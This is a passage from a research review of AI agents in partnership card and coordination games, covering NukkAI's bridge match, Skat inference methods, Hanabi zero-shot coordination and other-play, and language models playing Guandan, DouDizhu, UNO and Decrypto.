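In March 2022, the French company NukkAI tested its program NooK against eight world champions in Paris. Brogan's *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* reports that the champions played 800 deals, divided into 80 sets of ten. Each champion was declarer, playing their own cards and dummy's, while two copies of an older bridge program defended. NooK then played the same deals against the same defenders. It did better than the champion in 67 of the 80 sets, according to *Bridge to Explainable AI*.

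This was a good way to compare declarers, since neither side could benefit from better cards or weaker opponents. The result was too one-sided to be luck. If NooK and the champions had been equally likely to win each set, NooK would have won 67 or more sets about once in three billion matches.

However, the organisers fixed the contracts in advance, so nobody bid, and NooK and the champions played only as declarer. Declarer has no partner to coordinate with, so the only partnership was the pair of defending robots, which the match wasn't testing. The result therefore provides no evidence about how well NooK could cooperate.

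Noam Brown was responding to this match when he said that bidding is the hardest part of bridge. Vanian (2022), in *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games*, also quotes Brown as saying that playing with adaptable humans is "much harder than playing with a fixed bot". The fixed opponents may also have helped NooK as declarer. A robot that always plays the same card from the same holding reveals more about its hand than most human defenders would, and a program can learn such habits more thoroughly than a person who plays against the robot for two days.

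The match's supporters reply that the card play was demanding enough. After the opening lead, declarer still can't see 25 of the cards and has to keep revising a plan as the defenders play. The robots had won many computer competitions but, as Brogan notes, had never matched champion players. Stephen Muggleton of Imperial College London, whose group developed the learning method behind NooK, called the outcome a fundamentally important advance. The match supports a strong claim about declarer play, at least against defenders of this kind. NukkAI planned to work on bidding next, including how well a program could explain its bidding to other players.

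### Reading the cards in Skat

Skat provides more direct evidence about defence, because two players must cooperate against the soloist on every deal. Each player receives ten of the 32 cards, and the remaining two form the skat. The soloist can usually exchange cards with the skat before choosing the type of game. In *suit* and *grand* games, which have different trumps, the soloist needs at least 61 of the 120 card points. In a *null* game, the soloist must lose every trick.

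In Skat, a defender leading to the first trick has to consider about 42 million possible deals, many of which fit the bidding badly. Solinas and colleagues used 20 million human games to train networks that estimate where each card is. Their program multiplies these estimates to decide how often to sample each deal. It beat Kermit, a program whose developers considered it comparable to human experts, by nearly five points per game in both suit and null games.

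Multiplying separate estimates loses some information. A player's bids might show that they have the jack of clubs or the jack of spades but not both, and estimates for single cards can't express this. Rebstock, Solinas and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Based Inference in Trick-Taking Card Games*, therefore consider whole deals. For each one, networks trained on human games estimate how likely the other players would have been to make the bids and plays they actually made:

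weight of a deal = product of the probabilities of the other players' actions on that deal.

Suppose a partner has made two plays. The networks give those plays probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 on one sampled deal, and 0.1 and 0.4 on another. Multiplying each pair gives weights of 0.20 and 0.04, so the first deal counts five times as much. If human players tend to signal in a certain way, the networks can learn the pattern, and the program can use it to interpret a partner's signals. But the program's scoring gives little credit for sending signals, because it evaluates its own plays with an open-card solver, which assumes that every player can see all the cards.

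The new method helped mainly in defence. The table shows its gains in points per game over two other versions of the same program, one that treats all possible deals as equally likely and one that estimates each card separately.

| Game type | Gain over no inference | Part from defence | Gain over separate card estimates | Part from defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suit | 10.43 | 9.07 | 2.32 | 1.64 |
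| Grand | 3.55 | 3.14 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Null | 6.33 | 6.84 | 1.57 | 1.14 |

The last two grand figures are not statistically significant. In null games without inference, the defence gained more than the total because the soloist did slightly worse. As with the peasants in DouDizhu, the defence gains more partly because there are two defenders to improve. That is unlikely to fully explain the gain over no inference in suit games, where defence contributed nearly seven times as much as the soloist's play. Defenders also have more to infer, since they can't see the skat and the soloist's choice of game reveals a lot.

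Rebstock and colleagues also paired a new defender with an old one, which used separate card estimates, to see whether the new method needs a partner that reasons the same way. If it does, replacing the second old defender should help more than replacing the first. In suit games, the first replacement gained 0.59 points and the second 1.06, but the first figure isn't significantly different from zero. In null games the gains were almost equal, at 0.55 and 0.59, and in grand games both were close to zero. So there is little evidence that the method depends on a matching partner. Both versions learned from human games, which probably helped.

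In another experiment, Rebstock and colleagues gave a program the actual location of every card. It won by 9.82 points in null games, but lost to the program with separate card estimates by 3.25 in suit games and 8.49 in grand games. They did not explain this result. One likely reason is that the cheating program's search treats all players as able to see the cards. When perfect opponents would beat it whatever it played, the search gives no preference to a card that might lead real opponents into a mistake. A program that averages over many deals is more likely to play such a card, because the card wins on some of them.

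### Planning for the worst

*Knowledge-Based Paranoia Search in Trick-Taking* (Edelkamp, 2021) took a different approach to strategy fusion. After the first few tricks, the program looks for a card that guarantees a win however the hidden cards lie. If there isn't one, it uses its other methods.

This works less well for defenders. One of them may find a guaranteed win that their partner, who holds different cards, can't see. The search therefore has to allow for the worst possible play by the partner, which rules out most plans that need cooperation.

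Edelkamp tested the search by having programs replay 50,000 human deals under three arrangements for bidding and discarding. When the soloist used the search, the soloist won between 418 and 537 more games. When the defenders used it, their results ranged from 10 fewer wins to 93 more. The search clearly gave the soloist more extra wins, though these counts slightly understate its value to defenders, who also use it to avoid losing by a large margin.

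### Matches with bidding and defence

No bridge match since NukkAI's appears to have tested a program against champions in bidding or defence. In December 2025, Edelkamp's *Outer-Learning Framework for Playing Multi-Player Trick-Taking Card Games* described the contest between humans and computers in bridge and Skat as "still open", especially in bidding and the opening lead.

Edelkamp's latest Skat program uses tables of how often similar hands have won, built from more than 200 million human games and extended with 30 million games of self-play. One table helps a defender decide whether to lead a low card from a suit that includes the ace, taking into account whether their partner bid that suit. On 83,844 human test deals, the program's results matched the open-card prediction 84.78% of the time, up from 84.5%. Agreement with this prediction is a poor measure of cooperation because the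 prediction assumes that the defenders can see each other's cards.

Direct play between the versions is more relevant but inconclusive. In about 9,000 games with two copies of the new version and one of the old, the new copies scored 226,921 and 237,961 points and the old one scored 225,628. The two identical copies finished 11,040 points apart, while the weaker of them beat the old version by only 1,293.

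Edelkamp reports that by 2022 a Skat program had beaten a top human player in a match that included every part of the game, played over ten series of 36 games, but concedes that luck plays a large enough part that the best humans may still be stronger. The seating could also matter. If one person plays against two copies of a program, the copies defend together whenever the person is the soloist, so each has a partner that plays the same way. When one copy is the soloist, the person has to defend with the other and adapt to its play.

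## Partners who did not train together

Most bridge and DouDizhu programs partner with copies of themselves, so it is unclear how well they would play with anyone else. Cooperative AI researchers have closely studied how to play with unfamiliar partners, but mostly in games without an opposing team.

### Where team games fit

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts games by how far the players' interests agree. In a game of *pure common interest*, anything that raises one player's payoff raises everyone's. In a game of *pure conflicting interest*, the only kind in which cooperation is impossible, one player's gain is always another's loss. Games in between have *mixed motives*.

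Bridge doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories because North has a pure common interest with South and a purely conflicting one with East. Dafoe and colleagues note in a footnote that two-team games have pure common interest within each team. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) instead give two competing teams as an example of a mixed setting.

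Both descriptions are defensible, but calling bridge "mixed" can mislead. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* uses the examples of families and workplaces, where the same two people agree about some things and disagree about others. No two bridge players are in that position. North has no reason to betray South or to make a deal with East, so bridge avoids the problems of trust and commitment that make mixed motives difficult.

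Dafoe and colleagues want AI research to pay less attention to conflict. They estimated that 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics. They define cooperation as improving joint welfare. A better bridge partnership does not improve the joint welfare of the four players, because East and West lose whatever North and South gain. Team games can still help researchers study the skills that cooperation needs, such as understanding a partner.

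Players who share a goal may still not know what a partner's hint means. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls games of pure common interest "a particularly easy case", which is true of the players' motives but not of interpreting hints.

### A game without opponents

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed Hanabi as a test of this kind of understanding. In heads-up poker, an equilibrium strategy protects a player against any opponent, but how well a Hanabi strategy works depends on the partner's strategy. Players also have to work out why a partner acted as they did. A player told only that one card is red may conclude that it is playable, because the partner had little other reason to mention it. Bard and colleagues compare this to bidding in bridge, where players also communicate through moves that have other effects.

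Leaving out opponents makes the results easier to interpret. A Hanabi team's score, which can be at most 25 points, depends only on its own play and the order of the deck, while a bridge pair's score also depends on how well the other pair bids. But a convention that works well in Hanabi might fail in bridge, because it reveals too much to the opponents or because an opposing bid uses up the bidding space it needs.

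Bard and colleagues trained 50 two-player agents separately with the same algorithm and paired the ten best with each other, playing 1,000 games per pairing. These agents scored 20 or more with copies of themselves but far less with each other, and some scored almost nothing with any other partner. They had learned different codes. One used colour hints to show that the partner could discard their fourth card, while another used different colours to show which card to play. The scoring exaggerates the failure, because a team that makes three wrong plays gets zero however many cards it has already played correctly.

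Separate training doesn't always lead to incompatible codes. A second algorithm, Rainbow, learned nearly the same strategy in every run, perhaps because its agents remembered only the last action and so had fewer codes to choose from. Agents with hand-written rules can also be compatible. Four of the seven simple agents in *The Convention Gap* (2026) scored between 14.0 and 17.6 in every pairing among themselves. The best of them, Piers, averaged 17.6 with a copy of itself and 17.3 with an agent called IGGI.

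### Levers and relabelled colours

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked how designers should train agents to work together without having practised together. The designers are allowed to agree on a training method but not on the strategies it produces. Hu and colleagues measured success by *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

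"'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" uses a game with ten levers as its main example. Two strangers each pull one lever, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers look identical and are worth 1 point each, while the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine because it scores a full point when playing with its own copy. Two agents trained separately this way choose the same lever only one time in nine, so they average 0.11 points. They would do much better if both pulled the 0.9 lever, the only one they can both identify.

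*Other-play* is a training method that finds this answer. Let π₁ and π₂ be the two partners' strategies and *J* their average score. Self-play maximises *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises

average over φ of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Here, φ shuffles the nine identical levers. If the partners pull the 0.9 lever with probabilities *x* and *y*, their average score is

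0.9*xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)/9.

This is highest when *x* and *y* are both 1, so both agents learn to pull the 0.9 lever.

In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so there are 120 ways to relabel them. Hu and colleagues gave each player a random relabelling in every training game. An agent then can't rely on "blue" having a secret meaning, because its partner may see the same cards as red. The researchers trained twelve agents with each of four methods. Some agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable. The table shows average scores.

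| Training | With a copy | With agents from other runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play greatly improved cross-play while barely reducing self-play performance. Card prediction alone helped slightly more, although it was designed to improve play in general. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to rely on the literal meaning of hints.

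Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, with standard errors of about 1.2. In comparisons on the same deck, games with the other-play agent scored higher 15 times, lower three times and the same twice, which is unlikely to be luck.

This experiment also shows why cross-play is an imperfect substitute for testing with people. The self-play agent, which came from an earlier project, averaged 20.99 with agents from other runs of the same program, close to the best method's 22.07 in the table, but it did far worse with human partners. Agents from repeated runs of one program can share habits that people don't have. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers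 rarely check whether cross-play rankings hold for human partners, and describes a planned study with 100 participants to test this. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses artificial Hanabi partners based on a large set of human games, but it also treats play with real people as the final test.

Other-play can still leave agents with incompatible codes. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give an example with two identical levers and two rounds. Partners gain 1 point each round if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before making the second. In the first round they can only guess. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and either rule gives an average total of 1/2. Other-play provides no basis for choosing between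 the two rules. If one agent has learned to repeat and the other to switch, they always mismatch in the second round after matching in the first, and the average falls to −1/2.

Treutlein and colleagues solved this by having everyone rank the equally good strategies with the same formula and choose the top one. They proved that this is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues had defined it. But they rejected the solution because agreeing on an arbitrary formula is much like agreeing on a code, and zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without one. They proposed letting designers share general ideas but not programs or settings, and conceded that the boundary between the two is vague.

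Partners may also differ in how much they read into each other's moves. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) studies Hanabi agents at five levels, where higher levels rely more on conventions. When agents at levels 2 to 5 played a card straight after a colour hint from a copy of themselves, the play failed about 1% of the time. When the hint came from a level-1 agent, which doesn't use conventions, level 2's plays failed 4.6% of the time. Level 5, which relies on conventions most, had the highest failure rate, at 13.3%.

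### When an opponent can block a lever

The lever game can also include an opponent, who blocks one lever. The partners then score only if they both pull the same unblocked one. All three choose at once, but the opponent knows the partners' strategy. If the partners pull the 0.9 lever because it stands out, the opponent blocks it and the partners score nothing.

Strangers do better by ignoring that lever and choosing at random among the other nine. They match one time in nine, and the lever they match on is unblocked eight times in nine, so they average 8/81, about 0.10. They can't guarantee a higher average unless they can tell the nine levers apart.

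If the partners can talk beforehand while the opponent listens, they can agree on two levers and each toss a separate coin to choose between them. They match half the time and the opponent blocks half of those matches, so they average 1/4. No strategy in which the partners choose independently guarantees more. For each lever, let *s* be the square root of the probability that they both choose it. These square roots add up to at most 1. The opponent blocks the lever with the largest value, *s*₁, and the total chance of matching on the other levers is at most *s*₁(1 − *s*₁), which is never more than 1/4.

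| What the partners share | Strategy | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the rule "pull the lever that stands out" | Both pull the 0.9 lever | 0 |
| No way to tell the nine levers apart | Each picks one of the nine at random | 0.10 |
| A public agreement | Each picks one of two agreed levers at random | 0.25 |
| A public agreement and a secret random choice | Both pull the same randomly chosen lever | 0.89 |

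So the convention that is best without an opponent can be the worst choice with one. Other-play could allow for this if the training included the opponent's most damaging reply, ν:

max over π of [ min over ν of the average over φ of *u*(π₁, φ(π₂), ν) ].

This would lead the partners to the second row of the table. But a public agreement is better still, even though the opponent knows about it.

Bridge pairs resemble the partners in the third row. The disclosure rules prevent them from keeping their agreements secret, but two strangers can still agree on a published system a minute before play. SAYC became popular online for this purpose. The strict version of zero-shot coordination therefore leaves out the prior agreement that human bridge players normally have. Treutlein and colleagues' looser version is closer to bridge, since naming a system settles the main ideas and leaves many details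 open.

An obvious convention can be a good one in a team game, even though the opponents understand it too. Bridge players, for example, often bid a suit simply because they hold many cards in it, and the bid can help their side more than it helps the opponents. Whether partners should use the obvious meaning depends on what the opponents can do with the information. Hanabi can't be used to test this because it has no opponents.

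Other-play also has fewer interchangeable labels to use in these games. Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, but bridge suits have a fixed order in the auction and different scores. A defender's high and low cards aren't interchangeable either, because the high card may win a trick. Relabelling therefore can't prevent one training run from using a high card to mean "I like this suit" and another from using it to mean the opposite. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the method to changes that preserve the team's average payoff but not the rules of the game. That might help in bridge, but the tests were in cooperative games.

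### A bridge bidder trained to suit its partner

Instead of hoping that separately trained agents will agree, designers can train an agent for a partner whose system they know. Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding*, did this with WBridge5, the standard benchmark program, as the partner:

1. A network learned to imitate WBridge5 from a million deals on which it bid SAYC. On new deals, the network predicted 93.9% of WBridge5's calls.
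2. At each turn, a search sampled deals that fitted the auction so far. It tried up to four calls on each, simulated the rest of the auction and scored the final contract by double-dummy analysis. It then shifted probability towards the calls that scored best.
3. The network learned to imitate the improved choices, and the process repeated.

Two versions of the agent were trained, with different simulated partners. In the *compatible* version, the partner always bid like the original imitation of WBridge5, so a bid scored badly if the agent gave it a new meaning that WBridge5 didn't use. In the *partnership* version, the partner bid like the latest version of the agent itself, so both could adopt a new meaning over time.

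Lockhart and colleagues tested each agent in two ways on 10,000 deals. To measure how well it partnered WBridge5, they replaced one of four WBridge5 players with the agent and added up the gains from doing this in each seat. To measure how well it partnered a copy of itself, they played two copies of the agent against two of WBridge5. The figures are IMPs per deal with standard errors, and the last column is the difference between the two tests.

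| Agent | Partnering WBridge5 | Partnering a copy | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | −0.12 ± 0.05 | −0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Compatible | +0.28 ± 0.06 | +0.36 ± 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Compatible, with search during play | +0.48 ± 0.06 | +0.56 ± 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Partnership | +0.11 ± 0.06 | +0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Partnership, with search during play | +0.12 ± 0.07 | +0.85 ± 0.05 | 0.73 |

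The last column is the most informative about teamwork. Both tests count the agent's contribution in all four seats, so if its skill didn't depend on its partner, the two results would be about the same, though not necessarily identical, because IMPs don't add up exactly. The compatible agent's two results are nearly the same, but the strongest partnership agent loses most of its advantage when WBridge5 replaces its copy as partner. Ranking these agents only by how well they played with copies of themselves would therefore have led to the wrong choice of partner for WBridge5.

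Lockhart and colleagues report that all the agents trained beyond imitation were better partners for WBridge5 than a second copy of WBridge5 was. The evidence is strong for the compatible agents but weak for the partnership ones, whose gains are less than two standard errors. Still, the partnership agents didn't become worse partners than WBridge5. They started from its system and changed gradually, which probably kept most of their bids understandable.

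Because the agents stayed close to a known system, they were also less likely to win by confusing their opponents. As a partial check, Lockhart and colleagues looked at the roughly 20% of deals in which one side never bid, no matter which agents were playing. On those deals, the best partnership agent still gained 0.37 IMPs per deal and the best compatible agent gained 0.24, so at least part of the improvement came from better bidding.

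The test with a human partner was much smaller. One expert, who was also an author of the paper, played 32 deals eight times each in random order, sitting in every seat once with the compatible agent and once with WBridge5. The opponents were always WBridge5. The expert was told to bid SAYC as if with an unfamiliar expert and to ignore anything learned from earlier attempts at the same deal.

The pair with the agent, which played without search in this test, did better by 0.97 IMPs per deal, but the standard error was 0.76, so luck could easily explain the difference. If the agent's true benefit were 0.28 IMPs per deal, as with WBridge5, it would take roughly 940 deals for the gain to reach twice its standard error. The expert noted that the agent preferred simple, direct auctions, which are safer when partners interpret bids slightly differently. This could plausibly make it a good partner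 for people, but the observation comes from one person who helped build the agent.

The study covers only bidding and depends on having many deals bid in a single system. Lockhart and colleagues acknowledge that the method wouldn't work directly with a mixed group of human players who use different conventions.

### Human partners in Spades and Sueca

A much larger set of games with human partners comes from a Spades app. Cohensius and colleagues designed a bidding program, BIS, and analysed more than 400,000 rounds from October 2019. In each game, a person and a bot played against two other bots. All three bots bid with BIS and used the same program to play their cards.

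The two bots won 56% of games. Their true advantage may be larger, because the data include only finished games and people tend to quit when they are losing badly. A typical person on the app therefore contributed less to a team than another bot did. Because the person's partner was always BIS, we can't judge from this result whether BIS is a good partner for people.

The app's previous bots had won 54% against a person and a bot, but the improvement to 56% isn't enough to settle this question either, because the new program apparently replaced the old one in all three bot seats. The all-bot team would have gained two better players, and the person's team only one.

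The most useful evidence about teamwork comes from *nil* bids. A player who bids nil promises to win no tricks, for a bonus of 100 points or a penalty of the same size. The partner can help by playing high cards to win tricks that the nil bidder might otherwise be forced to take. These were the success rates when only one player bid nil:

| Nil bidder | Partner | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
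| Bot | Bot | 68.8% |
| Bot | Person | 70.0% |
| Person | Bot | 63.9% |

People seem to have protected a bot's nil about as well as another bot did. Their own nils failed more often, perhaps because they chose worse hands for them or played the cards worse. The comparison isn't perfect because BIS considers its partner's bid when it can, so it may have bid nil on different hands with human partners.

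The person and BIS also both bid nil in 691 rounds, leaving nobody to protect either of them. BIS never bids nil after its partner has, so the person must have bid second. Their teams lost an average of 29.3 points per round in these rounds. A bot can't prevent this mistake by bidding well itself, but one designed to allow for it might bid nil less often when bidding before its partner.

A fairer test of BIS as a partner would randomly pair people with either BIS or the older bot and keep the opponents the same. Researchers could then compare the results of the two kinds of mixed team, much as Lockhart and colleagues did with one expert.

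People want more from a partner than winning. Filipa Correia, Ana Paiva and colleagues studied this with robots that play Sueca, a Portuguese trick-taking game for two pairs. *Just Follow the Suit!* (2016) is about people's trust in their partners. For *Group-based Emotions in Teams of Humans and Robots* (2018), they formed mixed teams of people and robots that played each other, and measured how much people trusted their team and identified with it.

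These studies measure how people feel about a partnership, which may have little to do with how well it plays. People could like a robot that celebrates the team's tricks even if it doesn't help the team win more of them. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports that a team's score in Hanabi only weakly to moderately predicts whether people like their AI partner. Researchers who want to know whether a program is a good partner therefore need to measure both how well the team plays and how much people like the program.

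### Unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar opponents

Research on *ad hoc teamwork*, in which an agent adapts to new teammates, has mostly excluded opponents. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) describes the field as covering only agents whose goals never conflict, and *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that the vast majority of studies assume all agents share one reward.

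*Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies teams that work together rather than compete, using a version of the cooking game Overcooked extended to groups of up to five. Its agents coordinated better than ordinary self-play agents, both within their own team and with a group of strangers. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) is closer to a partnership card game because its agents face both unfamiliar teammates and unfamiliar opponents.

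Another approach is to train an agent with the mix of partners that makes its task hardest, as Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) do in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*. In their experiments, which included cooking tasks, agents trained this way were more robust than agents trained by self-play. The method resembles a team-maxmin equilibrium, except that the worst case concerns the partner instead of the opponent.

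A bridge player would need protection against both an unfamiliar partner and the opponents, but can't treat them alike. Opponents try to do as much damage as possible, so it makes sense to allow for any legal strategy they might use. If the partner could also use any strategy, they might bid seven no trump on every hand, and no preparation would help. A useful guarantee has to limit the partner to plausible systems, such as different versions of Standard American Yellow Card (SAYC), while leaving the opponents free to respond to each one.

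No bridge study since Lockhart and colleagues' appears to have tested programs this way. Even the 2026 tests by Li and colleagues used identical partners. Lockhart and colleagues tested their agents only against WBridge5, which was given no chance to adapt to the agents' bidding, so their results don't show whether a system that suits an unfamiliar partner would still work against opponents who had prepared for it.

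## Language models as partners and opponents

A language model is first trained on text that people wrote, including bridge lessons and reports of play, unlike a program trained only by self-play. Two models from different companies may therefore both have learned that a jump from one spade to four shows a weak hand, even though they never trained together. Researchers can partner them with each other, or with a person, without any preparation.

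Language models can also generate written explanations of their moves, which could make it easier to disclose a program's agreements to its opponents. But an explanation may not describe what determined the move. A model trained on descriptions of a convention may also still be unable to apply it to a particular hand.

### Guandan with a shortlist of moves

In *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent Based on Theory of Mind in Guandan*, Yim, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested seven language models without training them on the game. Two copies of a model played as partners. At each turn, a tool based on the self-play program DanZero picked the five most promising moves, and the model chose one of them.

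The researchers compared three sets of instructions. In the first, they asked the model only to plan its own play. In the "first-order" instructions, they also asked it to infer the other players' cards and strategies from their past moves. In the "second-order" instructions, they also asked it to consider what the opponents might believe about its intentions. Reasoning about what others know and intend is called *theory of mind*.

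The table shows average scores over 40 games against DanZero+. A team scores 4 if its members finish first and second, and −4 if their opponents do.

| Model (2024 test) | Planning only | First-order | Second-order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | −2.97 | −3.14 | −0.88 |
| GPT-3.5 | −3.40 | −3.27 | −3.00 |
| Qwen1.5, 7B | −4.00 | −3.30 | −2.80 |
| Qwen1.5, 14B | −4.00 | −3.62 | −2.98 |
| Baichuan2, 7B | −4.00 | −4.00 | −3.00 |
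| Baichuan2, 13B | −3.80 | −3.30 | −3.18 |
| ChatGLM3, 6B | −4.00 | −3.40 | −3.00 |

All seven models did better with the second-order instructions than with planning alone. This consistent improvement is more convincing than any single score from 40 games. Yim and colleagues describe GPT-4's best result as comparable to DanZero+, although GPT-4 still lost on average.

They also take the improvement as a sign that the models learned to collaborate with their partners. The experiment can't show this, because the first-order instructions covered partner and opponents together and the second-order ones added only the opponents' beliefs. A version that analysed only the partner would have been more informative.

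The shortlist made a bigger difference than the instructions. Against a simple rule-based program, GPT-3.5 averaged between −1.80 and −3.00 without the shortlist and between +2.40 and +3.00 with it. A player can have more than 80 legal moves, and the models nearly always chose one of the first few listed. The shortlist alone wasn't enough, since ChatGLM3 also had it and still lost slightly to the rule-based program. The main results don't include a player choosing at random from the five shortlisted moves, which would have shown how much each model added.

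GPT-3.5 also played worse in English than in Chinese, with its scores against the rule-based program falling to between −0.60 and −3.00. Yim and colleagues suggest that most writing about Guandan is in Chinese. If so, the model was drawing on training text about the game, though a worse translation of the instructions could have had the same effect.

### Copying stronger programs

In *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the games instead of only giving them instructions. To produce training data, they had the self-play programs DouZero and DanZero play 200,000 games of DouDizhu and 6,000 of Guandan, respectively, against rule-based programs. They kept only the winners' decisions where the player had a choice. They then trained three small models to predict the moves, using 700,000 decisions from DouDizhu, 950,000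 from Guandan and about 1.5 million from six other games.

The models again played against rule-based programs. Each model played 1,000 games of DouDizhu, half as the landlord and half as both peasants, and 20 games of Guandan, each with several rounds.

| Model (2025 test) | DouDizhu games won | Guandan rounds won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, no game training | 18.0% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no game training | 18.5% | 2.0% |
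| GLM-4-plus, no game training | 34.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before and after training | 8.7%, 85.2% | 0%, 63.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before and after training | 15.5%, 87.0% | 0%, 66.1% |
| GLM4 9B, before and after training | 13.1%, 88.2% | 0%, 69.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can master complex card games if they have enough good data. The gains are far too large to be luck, but they show only that a model can copy a strong program well enough to beat a weak one. A match against DouZero would be a harder test. The skill originally came from the teacher programs' self-play. What the models had read about these games before this training didn't help them much.

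Some of what the models learned in Guandan carried over to DouDizhu. After training on Guandan alone, the three models won between 29% and 46% of their DouDizhu games. After training on DouDizhu alone, they won at most 1% of Guandan rounds.

In a separate test of models trained only on DouDizhu, the larger model was unexpectedly weaker than the smaller one as the peasants. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen won 85.8% of its games as the landlord but only 57.0% as the peasants, while the 7-billion-parameter version won 82.8% and 78.4%. Wang and colleagues suspect the training data, which include both peasants' moves when the peasants win, even if one of them contributed little. The same credit problem arose in DouZero's self-play. But the training data can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model learned from the same data. And a peasant who seems to contribute little may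 have been passing at the right moments.

*LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* (2025) tried to directly measure how much a language model helps another player. In UNO, players compete to get rid of their cards, normally without teams. In the baseline games, two rule-based players won 36.38% and 35.00% of the time, and a third player, who moved at random, won the rest. Language models then replaced the random player, with the goal of helping the second player win. In the best case, with LLaMA 3.3-70B, the second player's win rate rose from 35.00% to 35.96% over 7,000 games.

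That gain is less than twice its standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, and it was the best of several attempts. The model could also have produced it without helping, because both of the other players would win more if the model won less often than the random player. To show that the model was helping, the researchers would need to find that the second player gained more than the first.

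### Clear to a partner, unclear to an opponent

Decrypto is a board game about words, with no tricks or hands of cards, but its partners, like bidders in bridge, have to communicate in public without helping an opponent. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, adapted it for three players. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4, which stay the same all game. Their opponent, Eve, doesn't know them. Each turn has three steps:

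1. Alice draws a secret code of three different digits and gives a public hint for each digit, in order. Each hint must refer to the meaning of the keyword with that number.
2. Bob and Eve separately guess the code.
3. All three players learn the code and both guesses.

A wrong guess by Bob is a miscommunication, and a correct guess by Eve is an interception. Eve wins after two miscommunications or two interceptions. Alice and Bob win if they survive eight turns.

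In Lupu and colleagues' example, the keywords are *star*, *jazz*, *thunder* and *plane*. Suppose the first code is 2-3-4 and Alice's hints are "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Eve knows nothing about the keywords yet, so her chance of guessing the code is 1 in 24. Once she sees the code, she knows that "Zeus" is a hint for keyword 3.

The next code is 4-1-3, and Alice's hints are "two", "clone" and "AC/DC". A geometric plane has two dimensions. Programmers can "clone" or "star" a project on GitHub, and Bob might also think of the clone troopers in *Star Wars*. AC/DC recorded the song "Thunderstruck". Eve may link the rock band to "bass", under 2, and guess wrong. But if the band's electrical name reminds her of Zeus's lightning, she will correctly choose 3.

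Decrypto's keywords work like the secret coin in the signalling game, because they let Alice send Bob a public message that Eve can't read. Unlike a fresh coin toss, they become less secret with every turn. Bridge rules forbid partners to agree on a secret key, so Decrypto is a better model of encrypted signals than of ordinary bidding.

Lupu and colleagues describe a good choice of hints with a formula. If the code is *m*, the value to Alice of giving the hints *u* is

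U(*u*, *m*) = β log P_L(*m* | *u*) + ε log(1 − P_E(*m* | *u*)).

Here P_L is the chance that someone who knows the keywords and takes the hints literally would find the code, and P_E is the chance that Eve would. The weights β and ε, between 0 and 1, reflect how much a miscommunication or an interception would matter on that turn.

Suppose an obvious set of hints gives a literal listener a 90% chance of guessing the code and Eve a 60% chance, while a subtler set gives them 70% and 10%. If both weights are 1, the obvious hints score 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the subtler hints score 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so Alice should choose the subtler ones. On the last turn, if Eve has no interceptions yet, a first one can't make Alice lose the game, so ε is 0 and the obvious hints are better. Bob can use the same reasoning to interpret the hints. If they would make one possible code obvious to Eve, Alice probably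 meant another.

### Partners with different associations

Lupu and colleagues also built two simple programs that show how secrecy can conflict with playing alongside a stranger. Both use *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. One uses GloVe embeddings and the other uses Word2Vec. As Alice, a program picks each hint at random from the *K* words closest to the keyword, excluding any closer to another keyword. As Bob, it matches each hint to the closest keyword.

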